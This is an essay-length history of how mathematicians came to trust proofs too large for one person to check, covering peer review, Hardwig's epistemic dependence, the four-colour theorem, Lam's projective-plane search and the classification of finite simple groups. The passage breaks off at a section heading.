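# How scientific communities came to accept results no single person could check

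## Checking, understanding and accepting a result

Mathematicians and physicists rely on many results that no single person has checked. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, and it fills hundreds of articles. In 2012 two teams, each with thousands of physicists, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century the best-known open question about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code written with the AI model Claude.

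Other researchers could not go through all the evidence for any of these results, but they still had to decide whether to build on them. Their decisions are easier to follow if we distinguish between checking that a result is correct, understanding why it holds, and accepting it as a basis for further work.

### What the words mean

A mathematical proof derives a new statement from axioms and established results, with each step following from what came before. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) calls the proofs in journals and textbooks "informal". They mix ordinary language with symbols and leave many steps for the reader to fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a fixed logical language so that a program can check it.

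DeDeo and Duede also give a short proof, with a mistake in it, of a theorem that goes back to Euclid, that there is no largest prime number. Suppose there is one, N. Multiply together all the whole numbers up to N, add one, and call the result M. Dividing M by any number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of one, so none divides it. Therefore M is prime, and since M is larger than N, the assumption was false.

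Someone who checks this proof line by line should stop at "therefore M is prime", because if N is 5, M is 121, which is 11 times 11. Someone who understands the argument will also see that the error can be repaired, since M must have a prime factor larger than N, which still contradicts the assumption that N is the largest prime.

Checking means finding out whether an argument establishes its statement. Understanding means grasping why the statement holds, well enough to explain it and use the idea elsewhere. Acceptance means that a community relies on the result in further work. The three usually come together, but Fukui (2026) recounts several cases in which they did not in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, an outsider's history of how mathematicians judge proofs. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces, online in 2002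 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several teams had written long accounts that checked the argument and filled in its details. Shinichi Mochizuki claimed a proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers a, b and their sum. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in it that they believed no small change could close. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the refereed papers in 2021, but the wider community has still not accepted them. Programs confirmed the result of Alpöge's proof within a day, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

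### What a referee checks

Most results go through ordinary peer review. A journal editor asks a referee, an expert who is anonymous to the author, whether the paper is new, correct and interesting enough to publish. Unlike a laboratory paper, a mathematical paper in principle contains its own evidence, so a referee could repeat all of the reasoning by reading it, but referees seldom do.

The best evidence on how referees check mathematics papers comes from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), which draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and more than a hundred referee reports. Editors usually ask only one person to check correctness, because the work is slow and they do not want to occupy two people with it. Checking a typical paper takes eight to ten hours, though some interviewees had spent fifty hours or more. Referees look for the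 outline of the argument, then go to the places where they expect trouble and skip what looks routine. They often know where to expect trouble because they have tried the problem themselves. One said that with a 70-page paper on a well-known question he might open it at page 37, "because I know that this is where the action has to be". Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and took the second on trust. Referees also trust a paper more when a respected author is working in a familiar area.

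Referees rarely find outright errors. Far more often they find a gap, a step in the proof that does not seem to follow, and ask the author to explain it. The author can usually close the gap with a few more sentences. In 1993, however, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took about a year to repair.

Journal editors disagree about how much checking they can expect from referees. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports a questionnaire sent to 27 editors, of whom 13 replied. Six said that a referee should check every proof in detail, and five said some proofs. On average they guessed that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking. These are the impressions of a few people, but a count by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport also suggests that many papers are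 not checked well. For *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport went through 84 reviews of published papers, all written by the algebraist George Bergman, an unusually careful reader, and judged that 28 of the papers contained a real error. The reviews were all in Bergman's own field, and Lamport had to decide what counted as an error rather than a misprint. For *From Euler to Today* (2025), Rivin ran an automated checker over more than 37,000 mathematics papers, and it flagged errors in work from three centuries, including seven pieces by Leonhard Euler.

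This would not have shocked the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed. One of them said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". They expected the rest to come later, as other mathematicians used the result and either ran into problems or didn't. With this approach, a mistake in a paper nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely.

### How a result outgrows one checker

Refereeing, for all its shortcuts, presupposes that one competent person could check the paper given enough time. That can fail in four ways.

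A proof may have too many cases for one person to check. Appel and Haken used a computer to settle configurations that no human could work through, and some philosophers objected that an argument nobody could survey was not a proof in the old sense. A proof may also have too many pages. Geist and colleagues cite Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres, on a fundamental theorem by Frederick Almgren whose proof runs to 1,728 pages. Hales thought he would be lucky to get through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of author and editors were reason enough to cite it. A large experiment may involve too many specialisms, because the people who build the detector, analyse the data and work out the theory cannot do one another's jobs. And a formal proof may be too long to read at all. According to Fukui, Alpöge's archive held 17,374,215 lines, so people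 checked the statement of the theorem and left a program to check the steps.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Checking a long proof by one author takes patience, and several readers can divide the work. More time does not help when a reader lacks the necessary expertise, as when a detector engineer would need to check a theorist's work. When there are too many cases or a formal text is too long for people to check, they have to transfer some of their trust from one another to a machine.

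### Hardwig on relying on others

Philosophers had generally held that rational belief requires having the evidence oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that this cannot be right for most of what people believe, or for most of science.

Suppose that A has evidence for a claim, and that B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig's thesis is that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too. These reasons are peculiar because they are evidence about A, for instance that A has the training and has done the work, rather than evidence for the claim. The case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has investigated it, and a chain of people who cite one another is worthless unless it ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig held that evidence about A can be enough even when B could not follow A's reasons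 if A explained them. Philosophers now call B's position epistemic dependence.

Hardwig answered the objection that a responsible person would study the subject and judge independently. He argued that a person can do this for any given expert but not for all of them, and that anyone who tried would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first only adds another expert to rely on. He conceded that someone who relies on an expert may trust a fraud, and that when the best experts disagree, that person should suspend judgement or admit to choosing on other grounds. His main defence was that if belief on authority were irrational, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

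Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics article with 99 authors, submitted in 1983. It reported an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to him. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then divided the analysis. They looked at more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and isolated 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on its share, roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

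Hardwig reduced the situation to a small network of people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C relies on A's fact to draw a conclusion. D combines C's conclusion with B's fact to reach the final result, and E hears of it from D. Nobody holds all the evidence, which raises the question of whether anybody knows the result.

If the answer is no, much of modern science is not knowledge, a conclusion Hardwig would not accept. If the answer is yes, perhaps D and E know the result through the others, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps the community knows it and no individual does, so that D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suspected that readers would find the second view easier to accept, since it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it, though it gives up the equally old idea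 that knowers are individual people.

Under either reading, somebody has to hold each piece of the evidence, and everyone else needs good grounds for trusting that person. Hardwig's network consists entirely of people, but a computer-assisted proof relies on a program for part of the evidence. The usual grounds for trusting an expert are training and honesty, and these don't apply to a program. Anyone who relies on the program needs reasons to think that it is correct and ran as intended.

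### Why mathematicians believe long proofs

Even a reader who holds all the evidence has reason to doubt a long proof, because each step adds a chance of error. If each step of a 10,000-step proof has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces this worry back to David Hume and notes that, at this error rate, any proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. For the 10,000-step proof to have an even chance of being correct, the error rate would have to drop to about one step in 14,000. Yet mathematicians are confident of many proofs far longer than 700 steps.

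The calculation assumes that the steps form a single chain in which one bad step invalidates the proof, but real proofs seldom have this structure. Viteri and DeDeo treat a proof as a network in which several lines of reasoning may support the same claim. If a conclusion depends on a chain of 200 steps, each with the same 0.1% risk of error, the chain has an 18% chance of containing an error. If two independent lines of 100 steps each support the conclusion, it loses its support only if both fail, which has a probability of about 0.9%.

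A claim can also support the claims it is derived from. A set of axioms, for example, becomes more credible if one can derive 1 + 1 = 2 from it. To study the combined effect of support in both directions, Viteri and DeDeo borrowed a model that physicists use for magnets. Each claim is either believed or doubted, and the claims it depends on and those that depend on it pull it towards their own state. A number β sets the strength of the pull and corresponds to an error rate per step of 1/(1 + e^(2β)), so a β of about 2.3 means one error in a hundred. The simulated reader starts out mildly inclined to believe each claim. When the error rate falls below a threshold, belief in the whole network jumps to near certainty.

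They ran the model on four texts by human authors and 48 formal proofs written in Coq, software for writing and checking such proofs. With one error per hundred steps, ten times the rate in the calculation above, belief in the final theorem still ended above 99% for most of the Coq proofs. It was 98.9% for the four-colour theorem, whose network had 12,407 claims. It reached only 94.1% for Wiles's proof, partly because a text for human readers does not mention a common lemma every time it uses one, so the network has fewer connections. The proofs also fell into modules, clusters of closely linked claims, which let a reader settle one part before the rest. Counterintuitively, past a certain point, more faith in the conclusion made the simulated reader less sure overall, because the steps no longer had any influence of their own.

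Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that the model describes how belief forms and does not establish that the belief is correct. A flawed proof can still lead to many plausible consequences, which would strengthen belief in it just as effectively. Viteri and DeDeo had no collection of failed proofs for comparison.

There is separate evidence that a theorem is often true even when its proof contains a bad step, as in the faulty version of Euclid's argument. Of the 28 papers in which Lamport counted an error, only 11 had an incorrect result. The mathematician Terence Tao found a small error in his own work while writing it out for Lean, another program that checks formal proofs. An expression in the paper became infinite in one small case, and Tao (2023) repaired the argument by changing some constants. Still, 11 of 84 published papers, about 13%, had false results. In the first batch of reviews that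 Lamport examined, two theorems were false because they relied on other papers that Bergman had also found to be wrong.

According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians will not use a theorem whose proof they have not checked until several experts say they have checked it. Experts have different backgrounds and approach proofs differently, so each additional expert may notice something the others missed.

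## The four-color theorem, 1976 to 1997

Having more readers makes a proof safer only if they can read it, and the four-color theorem was the first famous result with a proof that nobody could read through to the end. The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Each country must be in one piece, and countries count as neighbors only if they share a stretch of border, not just a point. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colors were enough for the counties of England and asked whether the same was true of every map. Appel and Haken proved in 1976 that it is.

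### A smallest counterexample

The proof starts by assuming that the theorem is false, so that some maps need five colors. It then considers one of these maps with the fewest countries. Any map with fewer countries needs at most four colors. The aim is to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist.

A graph is easier to work with than a map. It has a point, called a vertex, for each country, and a line, called an edge, between two vertices if their countries share a border. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there, which is the number of neighbours the country has. Colouring the map means colouring the vertices so that no edge connects two of the same colour. Wherever the edges enclose a region with more than three sides, one can draw another edge across it. Extra edges never make colouring easier, and the number of vertices stays the same, so the graph is still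 a smallest counterexample. One can therefore assume that every region is a triangle, including the one outside the graph.

Let V, E and F be the numbers of vertices, edges and triangles. Euler's formula for graphs in the plane gives V − E + F = 2. Each triangle has three edges and each edge borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E, and the formula becomes E = 3V − 6. Since each edge has two ends, the degrees add up to 2E, or 6V − 12. Adding up 6 minus the degree of each vertex therefore gives 6V − (6V − 12) = 12. Because this total is positive, at least one vertex must have a degree of 5 or less.

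### Kempe's proof and its mistake

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, tried to show that a smallest counterexample could not contain a vertex of degree 5 or less. Suppose it has a vertex v of degree 3 or less. The graph without v is smaller, so it can be coloured with four colours. The neighbours of v use at most three of them, which leaves one for v. The whole graph therefore needs only four colours, so it is not a counterexample.

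If v has degree 4, the same argument works unless its neighbours have four different colours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around v. The red neighbour and every vertex reachable from it along a path of red and green vertices form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring, because any vertex next to the chain but outside it is blue or yellow. If the green neighbour is not in the chain, the swap turns the red neighbour green, and v can be red.

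If the green neighbour is in the chain, a path of red and green vertices connects it to the red neighbour. Together with v, this path forms a closed loop, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No chain of blue and yellow vertices can cross the loop. Swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour therefore leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged. The blue neighbour becomes yellow, so v can be blue. So a smallest counterexample has no vertex of degree 4 either.

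For a vertex of degree 5, the difficult case is when the five neighbours use all four colours, so one colour, say red, appears twice. Kempe removed both reds with two swaps, exchanging red and yellow in a chain from one red neighbour and red and green in a chain from the other. Each swap is valid by itself. But a yellow vertex in one chain may lie next to a green vertex in the other, and after both swaps both are red. Percy Heawood pointed out the error in 1890, 11 years after the proof was published, and could prove only the weaker theorem that five colours are enough. Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, and it also took 11 years for someone to find a gap in it. Both proofs were short enough for any mathematician to check by hand.

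### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's plan was sound, although his proof was flawed. He knew that every map must contain a vertex of degree 2, 3, 4 or 5, which makes those four cases an unavoidable set. The members of such a set are configurations, small patches of vertices with given degrees. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, so an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem. Nobody could show that a single vertex of degree 5 was reducible, so later mathematicians looked for larger patches to replace it.

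Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who worked on the problem from the 1930s, invented a method called discharging for showing that a set is unavoidable. The method assigns each vertex a charge of 6 minus its degree. Vertices of degree 5 have a charge of 1, those of degree 6 have none, and the rest have a negative charge. As the sum above showed, the total is always 12. Moving charge from one vertex to another does not change the total, so some vertex always ends up with a positive charge.

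Appel and Haken give a simple example in their 1977 *Scientific American* account of the proof. Suppose that a graph has no vertex of degree less than 5, that no two vertices of degree 5 are adjacent, and that no vertex of degree 5 is next to one of degree 6. Let each vertex of degree 5 send a fifth of a unit of charge to each neighbour of degree 7 or more. All five of its neighbours qualify, so it ends with zero charge. A vertex of degree 6 starts and ends with zero. A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1 and could become positive only with at least six neighbours of degree 5, but then two of these would be adjacent. A vertex of degree 8 starts at −2 and receives at most eight fifths, and vertices of higher degree end with even less. No vertex ends with a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12. So if the graph has no vertex of degree less than 5, it must contain either two adjacent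 vertices of degree 5 or a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 6. These two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither has helped to prove the theorem, because nobody has shown either to be reducible.

The standard example of a reducible configuration is the Birkhoff diamond, four vertices of degree 5 surrounded by a ring of six. If a smallest counterexample contained the diamond, one could remove it and colour the rest with four colours. According to Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), there are essentially 31 ways of colouring the ring. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps can turn each of the other 15 into one that does. Four colours would then be enough for the whole graph, so a smallest counterexample cannot contain the diamond.

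A computer can do this kind of checking. A successful check proves that the configuration is reducible, but a configuration that fails may still be reducible by another method. Larger rings are harder to check. A ring of 10 vertices has 2,461 essentially different colourings and a ring of 14 has 199,291. Each additional vertex multiplied the computing time by about four.

In 1971, repeating such a check overturned an earlier result. Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state, had found a configuration with a ring of 14 that would prove the theorem if it was reducible. Heesch had listed it as reducible, but Shimamoto asked for a new check. Rumours of a proof were already spreading when the computer, after 26 hours, found that the configuration failed the test.

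### What Appel, Haken and Koch did

Appel and Haken began work at the University of Illinois in 1972. Other researchers were collecting reducible configurations in the hope of assembling an unavoidable set from them. Haken preferred to build the unavoidable set first, using features Heesch had noticed to avoid configurations unlikely to be reducible. Appel and Haken refined a discharging program for three years, but in late 1975 they abandoned it and did the discharging by hand so that they could change a rule whenever it caused trouble. John Koch, a graduate student, wrote programs to test configurations with rings of up to 11 vertices, and the group extended them to 14. If a configuration had not passed the test after 90 minutes on one IBM machine, or 30 minutes on a faster one, they replaced it.

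Appel and Haken finished in June 1976. By their own account, they had analysed some 10,000 neighbourhoods of vertices by hand and more than 2,000 configurations by machine, using 1,200 hours on three computers. The discharging procedure had 487 rules. The published proof relies on 1,482 reducible configurations, though other accounts give different numbers. According to Wilson, the preprint had 1,936, including repeats and configurations that contained others on the list, and they later cut the number to 1,405. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), gives 1,476, and *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, a comment from September 2026, gives 1,834.

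People could check the discharging, which Appel and Haken thought would take a couple of months, but not the reducibility calculations. Wilson reports an estimate that a person working a 40-hour week would need about five years to check one of the harder configurations.

Appel's daughter Laurel went through the 700 pages of detailed work and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken drew confidence from how easily the repairs went. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, another could usually replace it, so in effect there were thousands of proofs. In *the four color theorem* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who heard Haken speak at Yale, compares the proof to a bridge with a margin of safety. The alternative configurations protect the proof in the way Viteri and DeDeo describe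 for proofs in general, but only against isolated errors. A fault in the reducibility program could have affected every configuration it tested, including the replacements.

The best protection against such a fault was a second program. Appel and Haken submitted the paper to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, partly so that they could suggest referees. Frank Allaire, who was close to a proof of his own and had better methods for testing reducibility, refereed the reducibility part, and the referees checked the calculations with an independent program. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging in France, where Appel was on sabbatical. Mayer's check was thorough, but Appel spent much of his time there going through the argument with him step by step and explaining each difficulty.

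### Doubts, corrections and a second proof

When Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto in August 1976, the applause was polite. Many mathematicians there disliked relying on a computer, and some hoped for a much shorter proof. One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet graduate students, on the grounds that an improper proof would discourage anyone good enough from looking for a proper one. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem was true and made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Further checking cannot answer this objection, because it is about understanding. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* notes that no proof yet lets a reader see why four colours are enough.

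Other doubts concerned correctness. Rumours of a serious error began to circulate in the early 1980s, probably because of work by Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student who checked about 40% of the discharging part for a master's thesis. Schmidt found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. Someone also found an error in the drawing of one configuration. Appel and Haken answered the rumours in a 1986 article, and in 1989 they published a book of more than 700 pages that corrected every error known to them. Wilson says that nobody has found a significant error since. That is reassuring only to the extent that people looked for errors, and Appel and Haken wrote in 1986 that few mathematicians had read the papers in any detail. If the mistakes were spread evenly, Schmidt's result would suggest one or two more in the 60% that he did not check.

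In 1993 four specialists in graph theory, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas, decided to find out for themselves whether the theorem was true. They report in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994, revised for publication in 1997) that they tried to read the original proof and soon gave up. To check the configurations, they would have had to write their own programs and type in descriptions of some 1,400 graphs. They were more worried about the discharging, since as far as they knew nobody had made a complete independent check of it. They decided that it would be easier, and more fun, to construct a new proof along the same lines, which took them a year.

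The new proof needs only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. It gives each vertex ten times the charge in the example above, so the total is 120 and the rules can move whole units. The remaining step is to show that any vertex with a positive final charge has one of the 633 configurations nearby. The argument is short for vertices of degree 12 or more. If none of the configurations is present, no neighbour sends more than 5 units, so a vertex of degree d ends with at most 10(6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d, which is zero or less once d reaches 12. The proofs for degrees 5 and 6 are also short. Degrees 7 to 11 require about 13,000 lines of case analysis, which the four wrote in a formal language. A person can check any one of these lines, but checking them all took a computer of the time about 20 minutes. Testing the 633 configurations took about three hours.

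Robertson and colleagues put their programs and data on the internet. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote separate programs in a different language, ran them on two kinds of processor and found no discrepancies. Two of Thomas's students also wrote their own checks, one for each part of the proof. Robertson and colleagues' programs read the configurations from a file, while readers look at drawings in the appendix, and the two might not match. Robertson and colleagues suggested treating the file as the official list and the drawings as illustrations. One step of the proof required readers to inspect the drawings, so they added a program that checked the same property in the file.

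A person still could not check the reducibility of the configurations, which involved rings with almost 200,000 colourings. Thomas conceded that he and his co-authors had not proved their compiler correct or their hardware infallible, and that checking a program is much harder than checking a proof of the same length. He argued that a computer error was very unlikely to appear in the same way on every machine and with every compiler, and far less likely than a human error in the same amount of case-checking. This argument covers faults in machines and compilers but not mistakes in the code, which independent programs like Fijavž's can help catch.

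Later proofs reduced the reliance on any one method. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq. In *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), Steinberger used only the simplest test of reducibility but needed 2,822 configurations.

### Tymoczko's objection

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had raised a different problem in 1979, which rerunning the programs could not solve. He held that a proof has to be convincing, surveyable and formalizable. A surveyable proof is one a human mathematician can read through and verify, and a formalizable one could in principle be turned into a formal proof. Tymoczko agreed that the evidence for the four-colour theorem was convincing, but nobody could survey the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians believed the results because a physical machine had run a program and printed them. He called the argument a traditional proof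 with a gap, "filled by the results of a well-thought-out experiment".

Philosophers had traditionally regarded mathematics as a priori, meaning that it can be justified without evidence from observation. If Tymoczko was right, people knew the four-color theorem partly by observation, and anyone who called it a theorem was changing the meaning of "proof". He illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius among them named Simon. At first the others can follow Simon's proofs. Later he announces results with proofs too long for anyone else to read, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko saw relying on a computer as the same kind of appeal to authority, even if there is better evidence that computers are reliable. Hardwig's work on expert testimony, which came six years later, suggests that the Martians may be reasonable to believe Simon,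 but in Tymoczko's view they still don't have a proof in the old sense.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. He argued that surveying an argument is a way of finding out that it is a proof, and that a computer is a new means of surveying, so the concept of proof stays the same. He added that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Since mathematicians do not reject a proof because students have trouble following it, he argued, they should not reject one because they have trouble themselves. He also denied that mathematicians had checked every other proof step by step, and Greiffenhagen's interviews with editors, decades later, support him on this. His comparison with students is weaker, because a teacher can usually follow a proof that a student cannot, whereas nobody could follow the computer's calculations.

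Tyler Burge gave another answer in 1998, which accepts that people depend on the machine but denies that this makes their knowledge empirical. Someone reading a long proof relies on sight and memory to follow the reasoning, but neither is a premise in it. Burge argued that hearing a result from another person works in the same way. People are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have a reason for doubt, and they do not first need evidence from observation that the source is reliable. He extended this to computers, since their output depends on the reasoning of the people who design and program them. On this view somebody could know the four-color theorem a priori through a computer, although not with certainty.

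Burge's argument works best for a program that nobody has reason to doubt. The mathematicians who checked the four-colour proof did not trust a new program in that way, so they wrote another, ran it on a different machine and compared the results, much as scientists repeat an experiment. This fits Tymoczko's description of the practice, although mathematicians also reread long proofs by hand before they rely on them. Teller and Burge did not dispute that a program could be wrong, but they disagreed with Tymoczko about what kind of knowledge a correct program provides.

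Appel and Haken focused on which way of checking a proof leads to fewer mistakes. They argued that checking by hand is best for short, theoretical proofs, but that people are unlikely to catch every error in long, highly computational ones. For routine calculations like theirs, they thought checking the program was probably more efficient than checking by hand.

### Lam's search for a projective plane

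Tymoczko's comparison with an experiment fits a 1989 result even better, because the people who obtained it expected the computer to have made errors. A finite projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. In a plane of order n, each line has n + 1 points, and there are n² + n + 1 points in all. The smallest plane has order 2, with seven points and seven lines. Mathematicians knew how to construct a plane whenever the order is a prime or a power of a prime, and they had ruled out order 6. The first open case was order 10, which would have 111 points and 111 lines.

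Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz of Concordia University in Montreal showed by computer that no projective plane of order 10 exists. Earlier work, some of it also by computer, had established that any such plane must contain exactly 24,675 special sets of 19 points, each of which meets every line in an odd number of points. The three researchers listed the possible forms of such a set and tried to extend each one to a complete plane. The search took about two years, mostly using spare capacity on a Cray supercomputer in Princeton, and found no complete plane.

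A search that finds nothing is hard to check. If the search had found a plane, anyone could have quickly verified its 111 lines. But if a memory fault makes the program skip part of the search, the result looks the same as a correct one. In a 1991 article, Lam noted that this type of Cray reportedly had an undetected memory error about once in every thousand hours of computing. At that rate he expected two or three errors in the search, and the team had caught one by chance.

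Lam argued for accepting the result anyway because a real plane would be very hard to miss. It would contain 24,675 of the special sets, and the search could have found it by starting from any of them. Two or three random errors might hide a few of these starting points, but the chance that they would hide all of them is negligible. Like Haken's confidence in spare configurations, this reasoning applies only to random errors, because a programming mistake could affect all 24,675 starting points in the same way.

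An independent search in 2011 also found no plane, but it too relied on special-purpose code that others could not easily check. In 2021 Curtis Bright and four colleagues instead translated the problem into statements of Boolean logic, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". They gave these statements to SAT solvers, general-purpose programs that search for values that make all the statements true. When no such values exist, a solver can write out a certificate, a record of its deductions that a separate and much simpler program can check.

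Bright and colleagues confirmed that there is no plane of order 10. They also found inconsistencies in both earlier searches, which had reached the right answer despite mistakes. With a certificate, a sceptic doesn't have to trust the solver or the machine it ran on. The sceptic still has to check the mathematics that reduces the problem to these cases and the translation into logic, but people can read both.

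## Proofs spread over many authors: the classification of finite simple groups, 1983 to 2026

The classification of finite simple groups had no certificate like the one for the projective plane, which lets one person check work that no person could do. An expert could read any one of the articles that make up its proof, but probably nobody has read them all. Group theorists nevertheless began to rely on the theorem around 1980. One case had no complete proof until 2004, and an argument published in 1986 contained a mistake that became known only in 2026.

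### What the theorem says

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. There are 24 because any of the cube's six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations. Applying two members of a group in turn always has the same effect as applying a single member, and each member has an inverse that undoes it.

Mathematicians can split this group into smaller ones. Each rotation rearranges the three axes that run through the centres of opposite faces. The rotation that does nothing and the half-turns about each axis leave every axis in place, and these four rotations form a group. Treating rotations that rearrange the axes in the same way as identical gives a second group, made up of the six possible rearrangements. The group of 24 therefore splits into a group of 4 and a group of 6, and these split further into groups of 2, 2, 2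 and 3. A simple group is one that does not split in this way.

A finite group always splits into the same simple groups, just as a whole number has only one set of prime factors. Unlike whole numbers, different groups can have the same factors. There are billions of groups with 1,024 elements (Solomon, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, 2018), and each has the same factors, ten copies of the group with two elements.

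The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. One family is the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides. Another is the alternating groups, which are the rearrangements of five or more objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. The other 16 families are the groups of Lie type, which consist roughly of matrices whose entries come from a finite number system. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³.

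Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and Zvonimir Janko found the sixth in 1965. Twenty more followed within about a decade. Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently predicted the Monster in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. Nobody could state the theorem in its final form while new groups kept appearing.

Proving that the list is complete was harder than constructing the groups. It raises the same difficulty as Lam's search for a projective plane, because the result would have looked the same if the proof had overlooked a group.

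### How the work was divided

The classification, like the proof of the four-colour theorem, works with a smallest counterexample, in this case a simple group that is missing from the list even though every smaller simple group inside it is on the list. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed studying such a group through its involutions, the elements that undo themselves when applied twice. The elements that commute with an involution, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result, form a smaller group called its centralizer. The simple factors of the centralizer are therefore already on the list, and the task is to work out which larger groups could contain it.

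This strategy requires the unknown group to have an involution. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements and therefore contains an involution. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for the rest of the classification.

Most finite simple groups are of Lie type, so specialists sorted the possible counterexamples by the kind of Lie-type group they resembled. Solomon describes four compartments: small odd, small even, large odd and large even. "Small" and "large" refer to the size of the matrices, "odd" and "even" to the size of the number system. The specialists still had to prove that the unknown group consisted of matrices, so they defined the compartments by patterns among its subgroups instead. Groups in the small even compartment are called quasithin. The definition concerns subgroups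 whose size is a power of two and, for each one, the elements that leave it unchanged as a whole. Roughly, a group of even type is quasithin if these elements never include three independent, commuting ones of the same odd prime order.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American noted in 2015 that some put it closer to 10,000 pages. Referees reviewed one article at a time and could judge whether its results followed from those it cited, but nobody was responsible for checking that all the articles fitted together.

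### The missing case

In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete, but the proof of the quasithin case was unfinished. According to Wikipedia's *Classification of finite simple groups*, he had been misinformed about the status of that proof.

In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Michael Aschbacher, one of the leading figures in the classification, recalled that the proof was already somewhat controversial in the 1980s because of its length and complexity. Specialists found several gaps over the next twenty years and closed most of them quickly, but one presented serious difficulties.

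Mathematicians used the theorem before the gap in its proof was closed. A typical application reduces a question about all finite groups to a question about simple groups, then checks the simple groups on the list. By Aschbacher's account, this method had settled virtually every major problem in finite group theory that was open before 1980. Those solutions all depended on a theorem with an unfinished case. The gap was publicly known, and Fukui notes that the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane mentioned in print in 1994 that part of the proof had not been published.

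The successful applications were weak evidence that the list was complete. A missing group would have been discovered through them only if it was a counterexample to one of the results and somebody noticed. Sporadic groups are also hard to predict. *The Classification*, a short history of the proof, quotes a worry that another group like the Rudvalis group, one of the 26 sporadic groups, might have been ruled out by mistake by someone with "no overwhelming conviction that it existed".

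Aschbacher and Stephen Smith dealt with the quasithin case in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages, published in 2004. They found no new groups. Their work gave group theorists better grounds for using the classification, as they had been doing for more than twenty years. *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018), a post on Lipton's blog about proofs that use the classification, recounts the episode and adds that the post is not raising any doubt about the theorem.

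### Writing the proof down while the experts were alive

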